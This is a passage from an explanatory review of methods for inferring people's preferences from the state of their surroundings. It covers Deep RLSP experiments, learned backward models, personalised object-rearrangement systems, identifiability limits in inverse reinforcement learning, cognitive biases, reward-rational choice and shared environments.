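| Cheetah, backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hopper, run ends at a fall | 3,274 | 68 | 99 | 991 |
| Hopper, falls cost points | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

Each score for the three inference methods is an average of only three training runs, which matters most for the pendulum. Deep RLSP's average score of 303 has a standard error of 299. Scores on this task can't be negative, so one run must have scored about 900 and the other two almost nothing. Deep RLSP learned to balance the pendulum in one of its three runs, and feature matching never did.

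A pendulum controlled at random falls over almost at once, so random data contained hardly any examples of one standing up. For this task, Lindner and Shah added data from an expert that could already balance the pendulum.

On the cheetah, feature matching did better than the full algorithm. The gap for running forwards is well within the variation between runs, and it reversed when the methods had 10 or 50 states. The gap for running backwards is harder to dismiss, because with 10 states feature matching still scored 12,829 against the full algorithm's 7,917, and both results were fairly stable.

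The two hopper rows use the same policies. Deep RLSP's hopper hopped but tended to fall forwards, which ended the run in the first version. GAIL's hopper stood still or toppled slowly, so it lasted longer and scored more. In the second version, a fall lowered the score without ending the run, and Deep RLSP scored higher than GAIL.

Lindner and Shah also tried two skills that are hard to describe with a reward function: moving slowly forwards while balancing on the front leg, and travelling in big leaps. Judging from videos, they found that among the methods without access to actions, only Deep RLSP came close to either skill. It learned roughly how to balance from one state, though the cheetah sometimes dropped back onto its feet or fell over. GAIL also did reasonably well from one example, balancing on the front leg and head, but it barely moved forwards, and with more examples it stopped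 balancing at all. Deep RLSP learned only erratic hops from one state of the leaping skill, and needed 50 states to match the original fairly closely.

The researchers tried to measure the resemblance by training a network to tell each copy from the original skill. They expected the network to take longer on better copies, but it hardly separated the good copies from those that looked plainly wrong. The finding about skills therefore rests on how similar the copies looked to the researchers.

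### When the past has to be simulated

Feature matching gives state s the reward f(s₀) · f(s), divided by the length of f(s₀). Doubling f(s) doubles this reward, so it doesn't peak at the observed state. That suits running, where going faster than the example is better, but it may explain the failure on the pendulum, where going further in any direction means falling over. Deep RLSP's reward is also a weighted sum of features, but the forward simulation shows when the agent overshoots, and the next adjustment corrects for it.

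The gridworlds show more directly what feature matching gets wrong:

- **A cost that Alice accepted.** Feature matching concludes that the robot should save the last battery, because it ignores the one that Alice spent on the train.
- **Incidental features.** With the apples, feature matching also rewarded staying where the state had been observed, so the robot avoided the furthest tree.
- **Things that didn't happen.** An intact room has zero broken vases, so a feature that counts broken vases gets a weight of zero. If the feature had counted intact vases, the method would probably have worked. Deep RLSP gets the sign right either way, because it compares the room with what someone who didn't care would have done to it.

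Simulating the past is worth the effort when the observed state differs from what the person was aiming for, or when the evidence is in what they spent or avoided. If the state is a typical moment of the behaviour they want, copying its features may be enough.

The simulated bodies mostly belong to the second kind, and they are easier than a photograph would suggest because a state in MuJoCo includes the speed of every joint as well as its position. A single state therefore shows that a cheetah is running backwards, and the low speeds in the balancing state are evidence that the cheetah isn't halfway through a flip. A room that people have left is mostly at rest, so speeds provide little evidence of this sort. A cheetah's posture in mid-stride also isn't a trace, since it is gone a moment later. The only tests of Deep RLSP on traces are the gridworlds, where it used hand-made features.

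Deep RLSP's learned rewards were also unreliable. For the two skills, Lindner and Shah judged the policies that Deep RLSP had trained along the way. When they trained agents for longer on the final inferred reward, the results were much worse, with cheetahs leaping erratically or doing forward flips when they should have balanced. In these experiments, as Lindner and Shah acknowledge, the "human" and the "robot" were the same agent, so copying the policy was good enough. A household robot can't copy Alice's movements, so it needs a reward function that leads to sensible behaviour even in a different body. The learned rewards didn't always lead to sensible behaviour even in the same body.

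Deep RLSP still relies on an accurate simulator for its forward steps. When the researchers replaced the simulator with a learned model, the method found policies that worked in the model but failed in the actual environment.

### Backward models since 2021

The closest follow-up is the method of Chandra and colleagues, which, unlike Deep RLSP, makes proper use of beliefs about where someone started. But it requires known rules, so it cannot be used in a kitchen whose physics nobody has written down.

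Researchers have continued to develop learned backward models, but usually to train agents whose goal is already known. *Recall traces*, which predates Deep RLSP, starts from a valuable state and generates paths that could have led there, which the agent then imitates. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this family of methods and reports evidence that backward models generalise better than forward ones for agents learning from a fixed set of data. Pan and Lin (2022), in *Backward Imitation and Forward Reinforcement Learning via Bi-directional Model Rollouts*, similarly treat backward paths as expert demonstrations, and their agents learned MuJoCo movement tasks from less experience. *Learning to Reach Goals via Diffusion* (2023) uses the same two parts as Deep RLSP, a reverse policy and a reverse model of the environment, to teach an agent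 to reach specified goals.

A recent example is *Σ-LeWM* (2026), a model for robot control that predicts how a compressed description of the scene will change. During training it also predicts the previous scene from the next one and the action, because this improves the description. The robot doesn't use this backward prediction at run time.

Lindner and Shah found Deep RLSP's inverse models hard to train, so better backward models would remove one of the method's main obstacles. The features and the model of what people want would still have to come from elsewhere.

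### Learning from how people arrange things

A robot putting away the shopping may not need to know how the cereal got onto its shelf. If the oats usually go beside the cereal, the robot can put the new packet there. Kapelyukh and Johns (2021) built a system called NeatNet on this idea in *My House, My Rules*. It also uses a variational autoencoder, but to summarise a person instead of a state. The network takes the names and positions of objects in one or more scenes the person has arranged, and turns them into a short list of numbers, the preference vector. A second network uses this vector to predict where that person would put each object in a given list. NeatNet represents objects' names by how people use the words in text, so it can place a laptop it has never seen by treating it much like a keyboard or a monitor.

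Seventy-five people arranged dining tables, desks and abstract shapes in a simulator. NeatNet was trained on arrangements by 67 of them, and the other eight rated its results from 0 to 10. Its reconstructions of scenes they had already arranged scored 8.76 on average, slightly above the 8.51 they gave their own arrangements. Its predictions for one abstract scene, based on how the same person had arranged another, scored 9.65, while copying a random person's arrangement scored 5.88. That second difference is large, although only eight people gave ratings.

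The test with missing cutlery shows how much the preference vector helps. NeatNet placed a fork an average of 1.2 cm from where the person had put it, while the average position across training users was off by 15.1 cm. Left-handed and right-handed people formed separate clusters among the preference vectors, so the average fork position was probably between the two sides of the plate. The average position was slightly more accurate than NeatNet for the plate, which nearly everyone puts in the same place.

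*ConSOR* (Ramachandruni, Zuo and Chernova, 2023) removed the need for earlier examples from the same person. Its robot sees containers that someone has partly filled and infers the organising scheme from the contents. The location of a single object can distinguish one scheme from another. For example, if a spoon is with the other kitchen items, the person may be grouping objects by type. If it is apart from the bowls and pots, they may be grouping objects by how people handle them.

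ConSOR completed 98% to 100% of test scenes without a mistake, depending on the scheme. GPT-3 did so for about 40% of scenes in three of the four schemes. In the fourth, which puts one of everything in each container, it completed only 4% correctly, probably because it kept grouping similar things together. However, the researchers generated all the scenes from four fixed rules, and real people are less consistent.

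*Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* shows how much less. For its benchmark, PARSEC, 72 people each arranged six sets of objects in a pantry, fridge, bathroom cabinet, dresser or display shelf. Arrangements by the same person resembled each other less than those that followed a rule. A model had to put away objects from one of the six arrangements, using the other five, the objects already in place, or both:

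| Method | Evidence about the person | Objects put where the person had put them |
|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | Earlier arrangements and current scene | 59% |
| APRICOT, without questions | Earlier arrangements and current scene | 53% |
| TidyBot | One earlier arrangement | 44% |
| ConSOR | Current scene | 37% |
| NeatNet | Earlier arrangements | 28% |

The drop in ConSOR's score is steeper than it looks, because this table counts single objects and ConSOR's earlier score counted whole scenes. The paper plausibly concludes that using both kinds of evidence is best, but the top three methods also use GPT-4 and the bottom two don't, so general knowledge about kitchens accounts for part of the difference. NeatNet also had little training data for each environment.

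When a model scores 59%, people might still accept some of the other 41%. Someone may put the peanut butter on either of two shelves, and the benchmark counts only the one they chose that day as correct. The researchers also asked 108 other people to study a person's earlier arrangements and judge the predictions of four models. These raters tolerated most variations, but marked down irrelevant objects in places kept for easy access. For the hardest type of furniture, a grid of identical shelves, raters answered 27% of the time that none of the four predictions fully matched the person's preferences. Some of those raters added that they couldn't tell what the preferences were.

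### Deliberate placements and accidents

These models treat every object in the scene as evidence of where the person wants it. Ramachandruni and colleagues acknowledge that ConSOR assumes the robot already knows which items someone has put away on purpose. They say this is easy to determine for a bag of groceries and harder for things lying around a living room. ContextSortLM summarises a person's earlier arrangements as a set of preferences, and *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* notes that a coffee mug left in the fridge at random can distort the summary.

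NeatNet errs in the other direction. People sometimes preferred its version of a scene to their own. Kapelyukh and Johns attribute this to the network using patterns learned from other users to correct the noise in one person's arrangement. This helps when a fork is slightly crooked. But they also mention people who keep fragile glasses well back from the edge of a shelf, even though this makes them harder to reach. If few training users did the same, the network might move the glasses forwards. It would probably make a worse mistake with the house of cards, because most people keep cards in a box.

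*Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) criticises earlier work for assuming that the existing scene is correct. Its system, APOLLO, trains a small model on five of a person's arrangements and uses a language model only when the small model gives two places almost equal probability. It can also leave an object unplaced, which the earlier methods could not do. On PARSEC, it put 61% of objects in the right place, against 59% for ContextSortLM, and used the language model for less than a quarter of them.

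To test the effect of mistakes, Collin and Ayub used a new set of rooms and put one in five of the objects already in the scene on the wrong surface. Accuracy hardly changed. With ten objects in place, APOLLO's fell from 0.359 to 0.354 and ContextSortLM's from 0.243 to 0.229. The test scored only where the methods put the other objects, so it doesn't show that either method recognised the mistakes. Both methods were also wrong more than half the time, which left less room for bad evidence to lower their accuracy. A language model invented the 30 "users" in these rooms, so their habits may be unlike any real person's.

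An observer can infer preferences better by considering how objects got where they are. Suppose that one person in fifty likes cold mugs and keeps one in the fridge 90% of the time, while anyone else leaves one there by accident 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a mug in the fridge gives a probability of 0.65 that its owner wants it there. If the mug is there again after someone has used it and put it away, the probability rises to 0.99. If nobody touches the mug between two photographs, they count as only one observation, but a model that learns from snapshots could easily count them as two. If the milk is on the counter where the mug usually goes, somebody probably swapped them by mistake. ContextSortLM ran on a version of GPT-4 from 2023, and today's language models might well recognize the swap, but neither benchmark tests for this.

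The data makes the distinction hard to learn in any case. Participants in the NeatNet and PARSEC studies arranged virtual objects because researchers asked them to, so everything in the finished scenes was deliberate apart from slips of the mouse. Dragging a piano across the screen also takes no more effort than dragging a spoon. These arrangements are closer to demonstrations than to traces of ordinary life, and they lack the differences in effort that make some traces much stronger evidence than others.

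### Why things are where they are

Even a deliberate placement can have several reasons behind it. Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, point out that preference vectors hide these reasons, and propose four: an object fits the space, it is easy to reach, it belongs with related things, or people would expect to find it there. They turn each reason into a score between 0 and 1, and value an arrangement X as a weighted sum,

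R(X) = w₁f₁(X) + w₂f₂(X) + w₃f₃(X) + w₄f₄(X),

where the weights describe how much a particular person cares about each reason. The score for ease of reach, for example, compares how often someone uses an object with how accessible its place is, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A mug that they use every day (1.0) on a high shelf (0.2) incurs a penalty of (1.0 − 0.2)², or 0.64, which the score averages with the penalties for the other objects.

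Fashae and colleagues use the kind of reward function that RLSP tries to infer, with features that people can understand, but they got the weights by asking people. Sixty-three participants arranged kitchens and living rooms on a screen, then rated statements such as "I placed each item based on my everyday routine". A planning program that used these weights produced arrangements close to the participants' own.

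The reasons for an arrangement matter when something changes. Say a mug stands beside the kettle, and Alice moves the kettle to the other end of the kitchen. A helpful robot should move the mug too if she kept it there because she uses the two together, but should leave it if she kept it there because that spot is easy to reach. Both reasons produce the same original arrangement, so the robot can't infer the right one from that arrangement alone.

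Other facts, such as who owns a mug or whether it was a present from someone who has died, may leave no mark on an arrangement. *EgoAsk* (2026) has users teach a household robot this kind of knowledge directly.

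## Why one footprint fits many wants

Lindner and Shah illustrate the limits of their approach with Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A robot that sees only the room can hardly infer how clean Bob would like it to be, because the room would look the same if he liked the mess or had never worked out how to keep a room tidy.

Suppose the room gets messy every day and Bob decides each evening whether to tidy it. Write w for what a tidy room is worth to him and c for what tidying costs him in time and effort. If he is Boltzmann-rational, he tries to tidy with probability

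1 / (1 + exp(−β(w − c))).

The table gives four versions of Bob. One tries most evenings but usually fails, and another reliably does the opposite of what he wants, so his β is negative.

| Bob | w | c | β | Chance that an attempt works | Chance that the room is tidy next morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the mess | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Is too busy | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Doesn't know how to tidy | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.135 | 0.12 |
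| Does the opposite of what he wants | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.12 |

An observer could photograph the room every morning for a year and learn nothing about which Bob lives there. Each of the four Bobs is equally likely to produce any given sequence of tidy and messy mornings, so by Bayes' rule the photographs don't change the odds between them. This is a failure of *identifiability*, meaning that no amount of this kind of evidence could single out one answer. In the vase example, by contrast, each further crossing added evidence.

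A closer look at the room might show whether Bob keeps trying to tidy and failing, since he may leave half-filled boxes about. But if he is busy or likes the mess, he has mostly left the room alone, so there is no further trace to tell those two cases apart. A robot that tidies the room would please Bob if he is busy but annoy him if he likes the mess.

### Ambiguity without any mistakes

Some ambiguity would remain even if people had no limitations and the observer watched everything they did. Suppose Alice gets a bonus of 5 whenever she enters the kitchen, pays 5 whenever she leaves, and hands back any bonus she still holds at the end. Every route earns her what it did before, so she behaves as if there were no bonus. In general, her behaviour stays the same if each reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s becomes

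r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ · E[Φ(s′)].

Φ can assign any number to each state, and E[Φ(s′)] is its average over the states that may come next. γ is how much the next step counts relative to this one. In the kitchen example, Φ is −5 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 1.

According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour determines the reward only up to a change of this kind, however rich the data. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that a Boltzmann-rational agent's choices depend only on the differences in value between her actions, and the change shifts all those values equally. Researchers can add a rule that picks one reward function from the family, but the rule is a convention, and they learn nothing more about Alice from it.

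The convention can do harm when the environment changes. An observer might record the kitchen bonus as a liking for turning left in the hall. If Alice then swaps the kitchen with the study, a robot relying on that record will turn the wrong way. RLSP mostly avoids this problem because it attaches rewards to states rather than actions. It can't avoid another gap, which *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes in its account of identifiability. Behaviour provides no evidence about rewards in situations the agent never reaches, and the vase far from Alice's path was nearly such a case.

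Mistakes can make wants easier to infer. If Alice always takes the best path, the observer learns which path she likes best but not how much worse the others are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a version of this for people who are still learning. If the observer knows only that a person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, it can generally infer only their preferred action in each state. If the person is Boltzmann-rational, the observer can also infer how much worse they consider each inferior option from how often they choose it.

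That inference assumes that the inferior choices are mistakes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares machine learning with the branch of economics that infers preferences from sequences of choices. Both fields arrived at the same exponential formula, but economists usually attribute the apparent randomness to factors the observer can't see. Alice may have walked close to the vase because she slipped, or because she had noticed a puddle on the other side. The formula fits both explanations, so choices alone can't show how much of the variation is error.

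### Separating what people want from how well they plan

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who knows how the environment works and exactly what a person would do in every possible situation, which is much more than a footprint shows. The observer has to split that behaviour, the policy π, into a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) = π.

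Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that every reward function fits some planner. They prove it in one line by choosing a planner that ignores its reward function and always produces the observed policy, π. The observer therefore can't rule out any reward function, and a robot that acts on its guess can do great harm. They use an existing result about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the robot does, it falls short under some remaining reward function by at least half of the greatest possible shortfall.

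The natural response is to prefer simple explanations, and a planner that ignores all wants seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. By that measure, three absurd explanations of Bob do very well:

- He wants nothing, and simply behaves as he does.
- He wants to do exactly what he does at each moment, and does it.
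- He hates doing exactly what he does at each moment, and always picks what he hates most.

A very short program can reproduce Bob's behaviour from any planner and reward function that fit it, by applying the planner to the reward function. So no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each of the three absurd explanations is the behaviour plus a few lines of program, so all three are close to the minimum complexity.

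A sensible explanation probably needs more detail, because it has to specify how large each of Bob's biases is and where it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann's example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay. In one experiment the number was the last digits of the participant's social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people from different cultures, and even the same person on different occasions, disagree about what counts as rational.

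This part of the argument is a conjecture, and it has a gap. The argument needs a sensible account of Bob to be longer than the shortest program that produces his behaviour, not just long. If his behaviour comes from wants and a limited ability to pursue them, describing those might be the shortest way to generate it. Philosophers and economists have long failed to find a simple method for separating wants from ability, which shows that the problem is hard but not which program is shortest.

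Another of their results, which doesn't depend on the conjecture, is that every sensible pair has a reversed pair, with the opposite reward function and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever it is given. In the table, the Bob who does the opposite of what he wants is the reverse of the Bob who likes the mess. Tidying has a net value of +2 for him instead of −2, and he picks the worse option as reliably as the other Bob picks the better one. Reversing a pair takes only a couple of minus signs, so the two programs are nearly the same length. Which one is slightly shorter may depend on the programming language, so the difference is no evidence about Bob.

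The result assumes a programming language in which basic operations, such as flipping a sign, take little code. It also allows every conceivable planner. Armstrong and Mindermann considered some stricter definitions of simplicity, but counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the absurd explanations. Limiting the complexity of only the reward function or only the planner doesn't either, because in each absurd explanation one of the two is trivial.

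### Assumptions that people share

People nevertheless judge what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation or from a preference for simplicity. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as a reasonable want or a mistake. *preferences as an instinctive stance* adds that people attribute preferences to find out what would satisfy someone, which is different from predicting what they will do. The shortest program for predicting Bob's behavior needn't contain anything we would call a want.

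Even the weak normative assumption that people mostly pursue what they want implies that β is positive, which rules out the reversed Bob. RLSP assumes far more, since it fixes the whole planner in advance and leaves only the reward weights to infer. But no general assumption about human nature will show whether Bob is busy or likes the mess, because ordinary people can be either. That ambiguity is a problem for every learner, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is mainly a problem for learners designed to start with no assumptions about people.

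Evidence about how someone reached a decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a very strong hand who calls a bet from a confident opponent. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with her opponent, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. These opposite wants lead to the same call, so the chips on the table afterwards would not show which one she had. Someone who could read her reasoning could tell, provided they knew which of her thoughts were about the cards and which were about him.

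### Temptation and false beliefs

If researchers describe people's limitations explicitly, an algorithm can infer them along with the wants. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for temptation. Their agents walk through a small town to find somewhere to eat, and may be wrong about which places are open. They also value a reward U that is d steps away at only

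U / (1 + k · d),

where k is how strongly they discount the future. Under this rule, preferences can reverse as a reward gets close. Take k = 1, a vegetarian café worth 7, and a doughnut shop worth 4 on the way there. From a starting point three steps from the doughnuts and five from the café, the doughnuts are worth 4/4 = 1 and the café 7/6 ≈ 1.17, so the agent sets off for the café. At the doughnut shop's door, the doughnuts are worth 4 and the café, still two steps away, only 7/3 ≈ 2.3. A *naive* agent doesn't foresee this and ends up eating doughnuts. A *sophisticated* agent foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

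The algorithm uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations of wants, beliefs, discounting, foresight and random error fit the route. Evans and colleagues compared its results with people's explanations. They told 120 people that the agent knew the town and showed them earlier trips to the café. These participants gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Another 71 people, who had no such background, wrote their own explanations. They more often suggested that the agent hadn't known about a nearer doughnut shop, wrongly thought a noodle shop was open, or simply preferred one place to another. The same three kinds of explanation ranked highest in the algorithm's results.

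In the last experiment, 50 people saw an agent eat doughnuts on two trips and go to the café on the third, by the long route. Counting visits would suggest a preference for doughnuts. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of participants chose the café. Evans and colleagues call this a majority and give a margin of 7 percentage points as a 95% confidence interval. But with 50 people, 7 points is about one standard error, so the interval should be about twice as wide. The result therefore shows that many people look beyond the number of visits, but not that most do. The similarity of the two percentages also means little, because if every participant had been 59% sure of the café and picked the more likely answer, all of them would have picked the café.

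The long route made temptation a plausible explanation in this work, but a footprint seldom preserves routes. Doughnut boxes in Bob's bin would look the same whether he had set out for doughnuts or for a salad. The researchers also had to decide whether the agent's preference at home or at the shop door counts as real. They chose the preference without discounting. Many people would agree with that choice, but it is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and the observed behaviour doesn't establish it.

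### When people misjudge how things turned out

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that some biases can't be detected from choices alone. In the paper's setup, a user repeatedly picks among options and learns from each outcome. An observer sees the choices but not the outcomes, like a robot that finds takeaway boxes in the kitchen but doesn't know how the food tasted.

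Suppose half of a restaurant's meals are good, and Bob remembers 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones as good. He remembers 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 60% of all his meals as good, so his orders will follow the same pattern as those of someone with an accurate memory whose restaurant serves good meals 60% of the time. An observer couldn't tell the two people apart by seeing more of their boxes, but might be able to if they knew how good the restaurant really was.

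The result covers biases that don't depend on what the person believes. Confirmation bias does, because people discount bad outcomes more when they already think well of an option. Biechy and colleagues show that a person with this bias may stay with an inferior option forever. Even after leaving years of boxes from one restaurant, Bob might like another better if he judged all his meals fairly. An observer can detect the bias by making a trusted option fail several times in a row. An unbiased person eventually gives up on the option, while a sufficiently confident person with confirmation bias keeps choosing it. Whether an observer could detect the bias just by watching is an open question.

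A household robot could try to find out how Bob reasons by leaving an empty storage box in his room and seeing whether he uses it. This would be kinder than spoiling his dinner several times.

### What people never had to do, or couldn't

An observer who watches people act at least knows what they were doing. The state of an environment also includes much that nobody caused, and it may have stayed as it is for reasons unrelated to what anyone wants.

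The traces people leave may not show that they want something they did nothing to produce. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the air. If nothing Alice can do would noticeably change the amount of oxygen in her house, the probability of finding it there is the same under every reward function, so RLSP leaves oxygen's weight at zero. RLSP could even infer from a fire in the grate that people want less oxygen, much as it inferred in the battery test that Alice disliked batteries because she had used one up. Shah and colleagues consider the problem minor for household robots and potentially important for more capable systems. But there are smaller examples in homes, such as daylight. Nobody in a flat makes it, so a robot that considers only what people have worked for might stack boxes against the window.

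People may leave something they dislike in place because changing it would cost too much. Lindner and Shah stress the difference between what people designed and what they couldn't control. Imagine a tenant with ugly bathroom tiles. If she would gain 5 units from new tiles and replacing them costs 8, the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 gives only a 5% chance that she replaces them. An observer who began at even odds between this tenant and one who loves the tiles would, on seeing them still there, raise the probability of the second only to 0.51. If people make few mistakes, the cost of a change is an upper limit on how much they want it if they haven't made it, and a lower limit on how much they wanted it if they have.

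Economists often report limits like these rather than a single answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) takes choices from several environments and returns a set of possible preferences and a set of possible costs of paying attention. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) uses sequences of actions to narrow down preferences without assuming anything about what the person believed. For Bob's room, an answer of this type would be that either w − c is about −2 or he has tried and failed.

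**Some traces reflect things people used to want.** A piano may stay in a living room for decades after the last person who played it has left. Heavy, durable objects outlast the wants behind them, which is another example of selective survival. If there is a 10% chance each year that someone's taste in furniture changes, the chance that it stays the same for ten years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. RLSP assumes one fixed reward function, so it would treat the piano and this morning's milk as equally good evidence of current wants. The milk is better evidence, because somebody has to keep buying it.

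Each of these problems can make an observer too ready to conclude that people like things as they are. RLSP's inferred reward has this tendency, and a learner that rewarded only the observed state would be the extreme case. That would be like explaining Bob's actions by saying that he wants to do exactly what he does, but applied to states instead of actions. Leaving things alone may still be sensible while a robot is unsure, since Bob can tidy later but may not be able to restore an order that the robot has destroyed. However, this reason for caution doesn't make it more likely that Bob enjoys the mess.

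### Looking when circumstances change

Photographs from Bob's holiday might help us tell the busy Bob from the one who likes the mess, but more photographs of his ordinary weeks won't. Suppose that he has plenty of time on holiday, so the penalty for tidying is only 1, even for the busy Bob. His chance of tidying on a given evening rises from 0.12 to 0.88, while the Bob who likes the mess stays at 0.12. One tidy morning then favours the busy Bob by about seven to one, and two favour him by about 55 to one if he decides afresh each evening. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise lists extra environments among the things that can narrow down a reward function.

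The inference works only if Bob's tastes don't change on holiday and the observer knows that he has more time. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanation still fits too, because a Bob who hates tidy rooms, enjoys the work of tidying most when he is busy, and always does the opposite of what he wants would produce the photographs from both periods. A change in circumstances can help the observer choose between ordinary explanations, but they still need an assumption to rule out perverse ones like this.

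### Asking, and combining the answers

*Reward-rational choice* is Jeon and colleagues' name for their framework, which treats every kind of evidence as a choice. For each kind of evidence, the designer specifies the set C of options that the person could have chosen and a *grounding function* ψ, which translates each option into trajectories. The Boltzmann formula then becomes

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))),

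where r(ψ(c)) is the average reward of the trajectories that c stands for. For instance, a person who switches a robot off has chosen between letting it continue and having it stand still from then on.

When the evidence is a room, this formula averages over all the routes to a state, and its answer can differ greatly from RLSP's. Suppose state A has one sensible route worth 2 and three aimless ones worth −2 each, while state B has a single route worth 0. With β = 1, the averages are −1 and 0, which gives A a probability of 0.27. RLSP sums over the routes instead, and gives A about 0.89 if each action has only one possible outcome. RLSP's answer is more plausible if people choose their routes, since Alice wouldn't avoid a state merely because some routes to it are aimless.

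Jeon and colleagues combine different pieces of evidence by multiplying their probabilities:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r, C₁) × … × P(cₙ | r, Cₙ).

Each piece has its own option set and its own β. Suppose the observer thinks Bob is equally likely to be busy or to like the mess, and Bob then asks the robot to tidy up. If a busy Bob would ask with probability 0.5 and a Bob who likes the mess would ask with probability 0.05, the probability that he is busy rises to 0.91. The mess contributes a factor of one, so it doesn't change these odds, but the room can still provide evidence about other things, such as whether he cares about the vase.

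The same framework can help a robot decide what to ask. It picks the kind of evidence with the greatest expected information gain,

E[ log( P(c | r) / P(c) ) ],

which averages over the answers it might get and the reward functions it still considers possible. At even odds between the two Bobs, another photograph of an ordinary morning is worth 0 bits. A yes-or-no question that either Bob would answer accurately 90% of the time is worth about 0.53 bits, out of a possible 1. The robot can subtract a cost for bothering him. In Jeon and colleagues' own tests, demonstrations were the most informative evidence at first, and comparisons between two options became better once the robot knew roughly what the person wanted.

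The multiplication is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent once the reward function is given. Bob's request and his mess may not be, since a bad week could cause both. The option sets can also be wrong, as Jeon and colleagues acknowledge. If Bob has no cupboards, a tidy room was never among his options, and a robot that counts it as one will wrongly conclude that he rejected it. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, answers that compare options reveal differences in reward only among the kinds of options that people compared.

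*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that it will never be realistic to remove all the ambiguity, except perhaps in very narrow domains. A robot can often manage without doing so. The busy Bob and the Bob who doesn't know how to tidy both want a clear floor, so a robot that can't tell them apart can clear it for either. To prevent the same mess next week, it has to tell them apart, because the first needs time and the second needs somewhere to put things.

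## When several agents shaped the same environment

If Bob shares his flat with Carol, a messy living room becomes even harder to interpret, because either of them could have made the mess and either could have cleared it up. Deep RLSP, the algorithm that simulates the past backwards, models the environment as the work of a single agent. Lindner and Shah acknowledge that many people act at once in any realistic environment. They expect that new algorithms will be needed to handle the constraints people impose on one another, which their model leaves out.

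### Telling the flatmates apart

Some traces depend on everyone who used a room, and others on only one person. Suppose Bob and Carol have each crossed the room with the vase ten times, and the observer starts by giving each of them an independent 50% chance of caring about it. If the vase is intact, the probability that Bob cares is 0.95, the same as if he lived alone, and the probability that both care is about 0.90. A broken vase is much weaker evidence about either of them than it would be about someone living alone. If careful people never break vases, it would prove that Bob didn't care if he lived alone, but with Carol in the flat it raises the probability that he doesn't care only from 0.5 to 0.67.

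A full basket of apples could have been filled by several people or by one keen picker. People can sometimes tell whether one visitor or two left two piles of crumbs, but that doesn't show which visitor wanted what. Similarly, a district's voting totals don't show who voted for whom.

The state of a room also favours whoever spends more time in it. Suppose Carol strongly wants the window open and Bob just as strongly wants it shut. Each sets it as they like when they walk past, and Carol, who works from home, walks past nine times as often. Someone who drops in at random finds the window open 90% of the time. If they assume a single Boltzmann-rational occupant with β = 1, they infer a preference for an open window of ln 9, or about 2.2 units, which matches neither flatmate's preference. A robot that acted on this estimate would side with Carol because she is at home more. That may be fair,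 but nobody has decided that it is. If the robot knew the flatmates' timetables, it could learn Bob's preference by checking the window after he had spent an evening alone.

Unequal power can hide a preference too. Suppose that Carol owns the flat, that having the window shut is worth 3 units to Bob, and that he expects shutting it to start a quarrel worth −5 to him. Under the Boltzmann formula, he shuts it only 12% of the times he walks past. An observer who leaves out the quarrel will wrongly conclude that he prefers the window open.

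People learn to allow for such pressures during childhood. *Reading the room* showed children toys in high or low places, with or without other people who might compete for them, and asked what the owners preferred. A toy on a high shelf is awkward to reach, which suggests that its owner rarely wants it, unless she put it there to keep it from her brother. Six- and seven-year-olds combined the toy's location with the social situation, as adults did. Four- and five-year-olds did not, although they could predict where an owner would put a toy. Inferring a preference from an object's place in a shared room therefore seems harder than predicting where its owner would put it.

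### Two herders and a bare pasture

Even an observer who knows exactly who did what can misjudge what people want if their choices depend on one another. Suppose two herders share a pasture, and each decides whether to restrain their animals or graze them heavily. The table gives the payoffs for each outcome, with the first herder's listed first.

| | Second herder restrains | Second herder grazes heavily |
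|---|---|---|
| First herder restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First herder grazes heavily | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Heavy grazing gains a herder 1 unit whatever the other does, and reduces the other's payoff by 2. If both follow their own interest, they graze the pasture bare and get 2 units each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping it green. This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither herder could do better by changing course alone.

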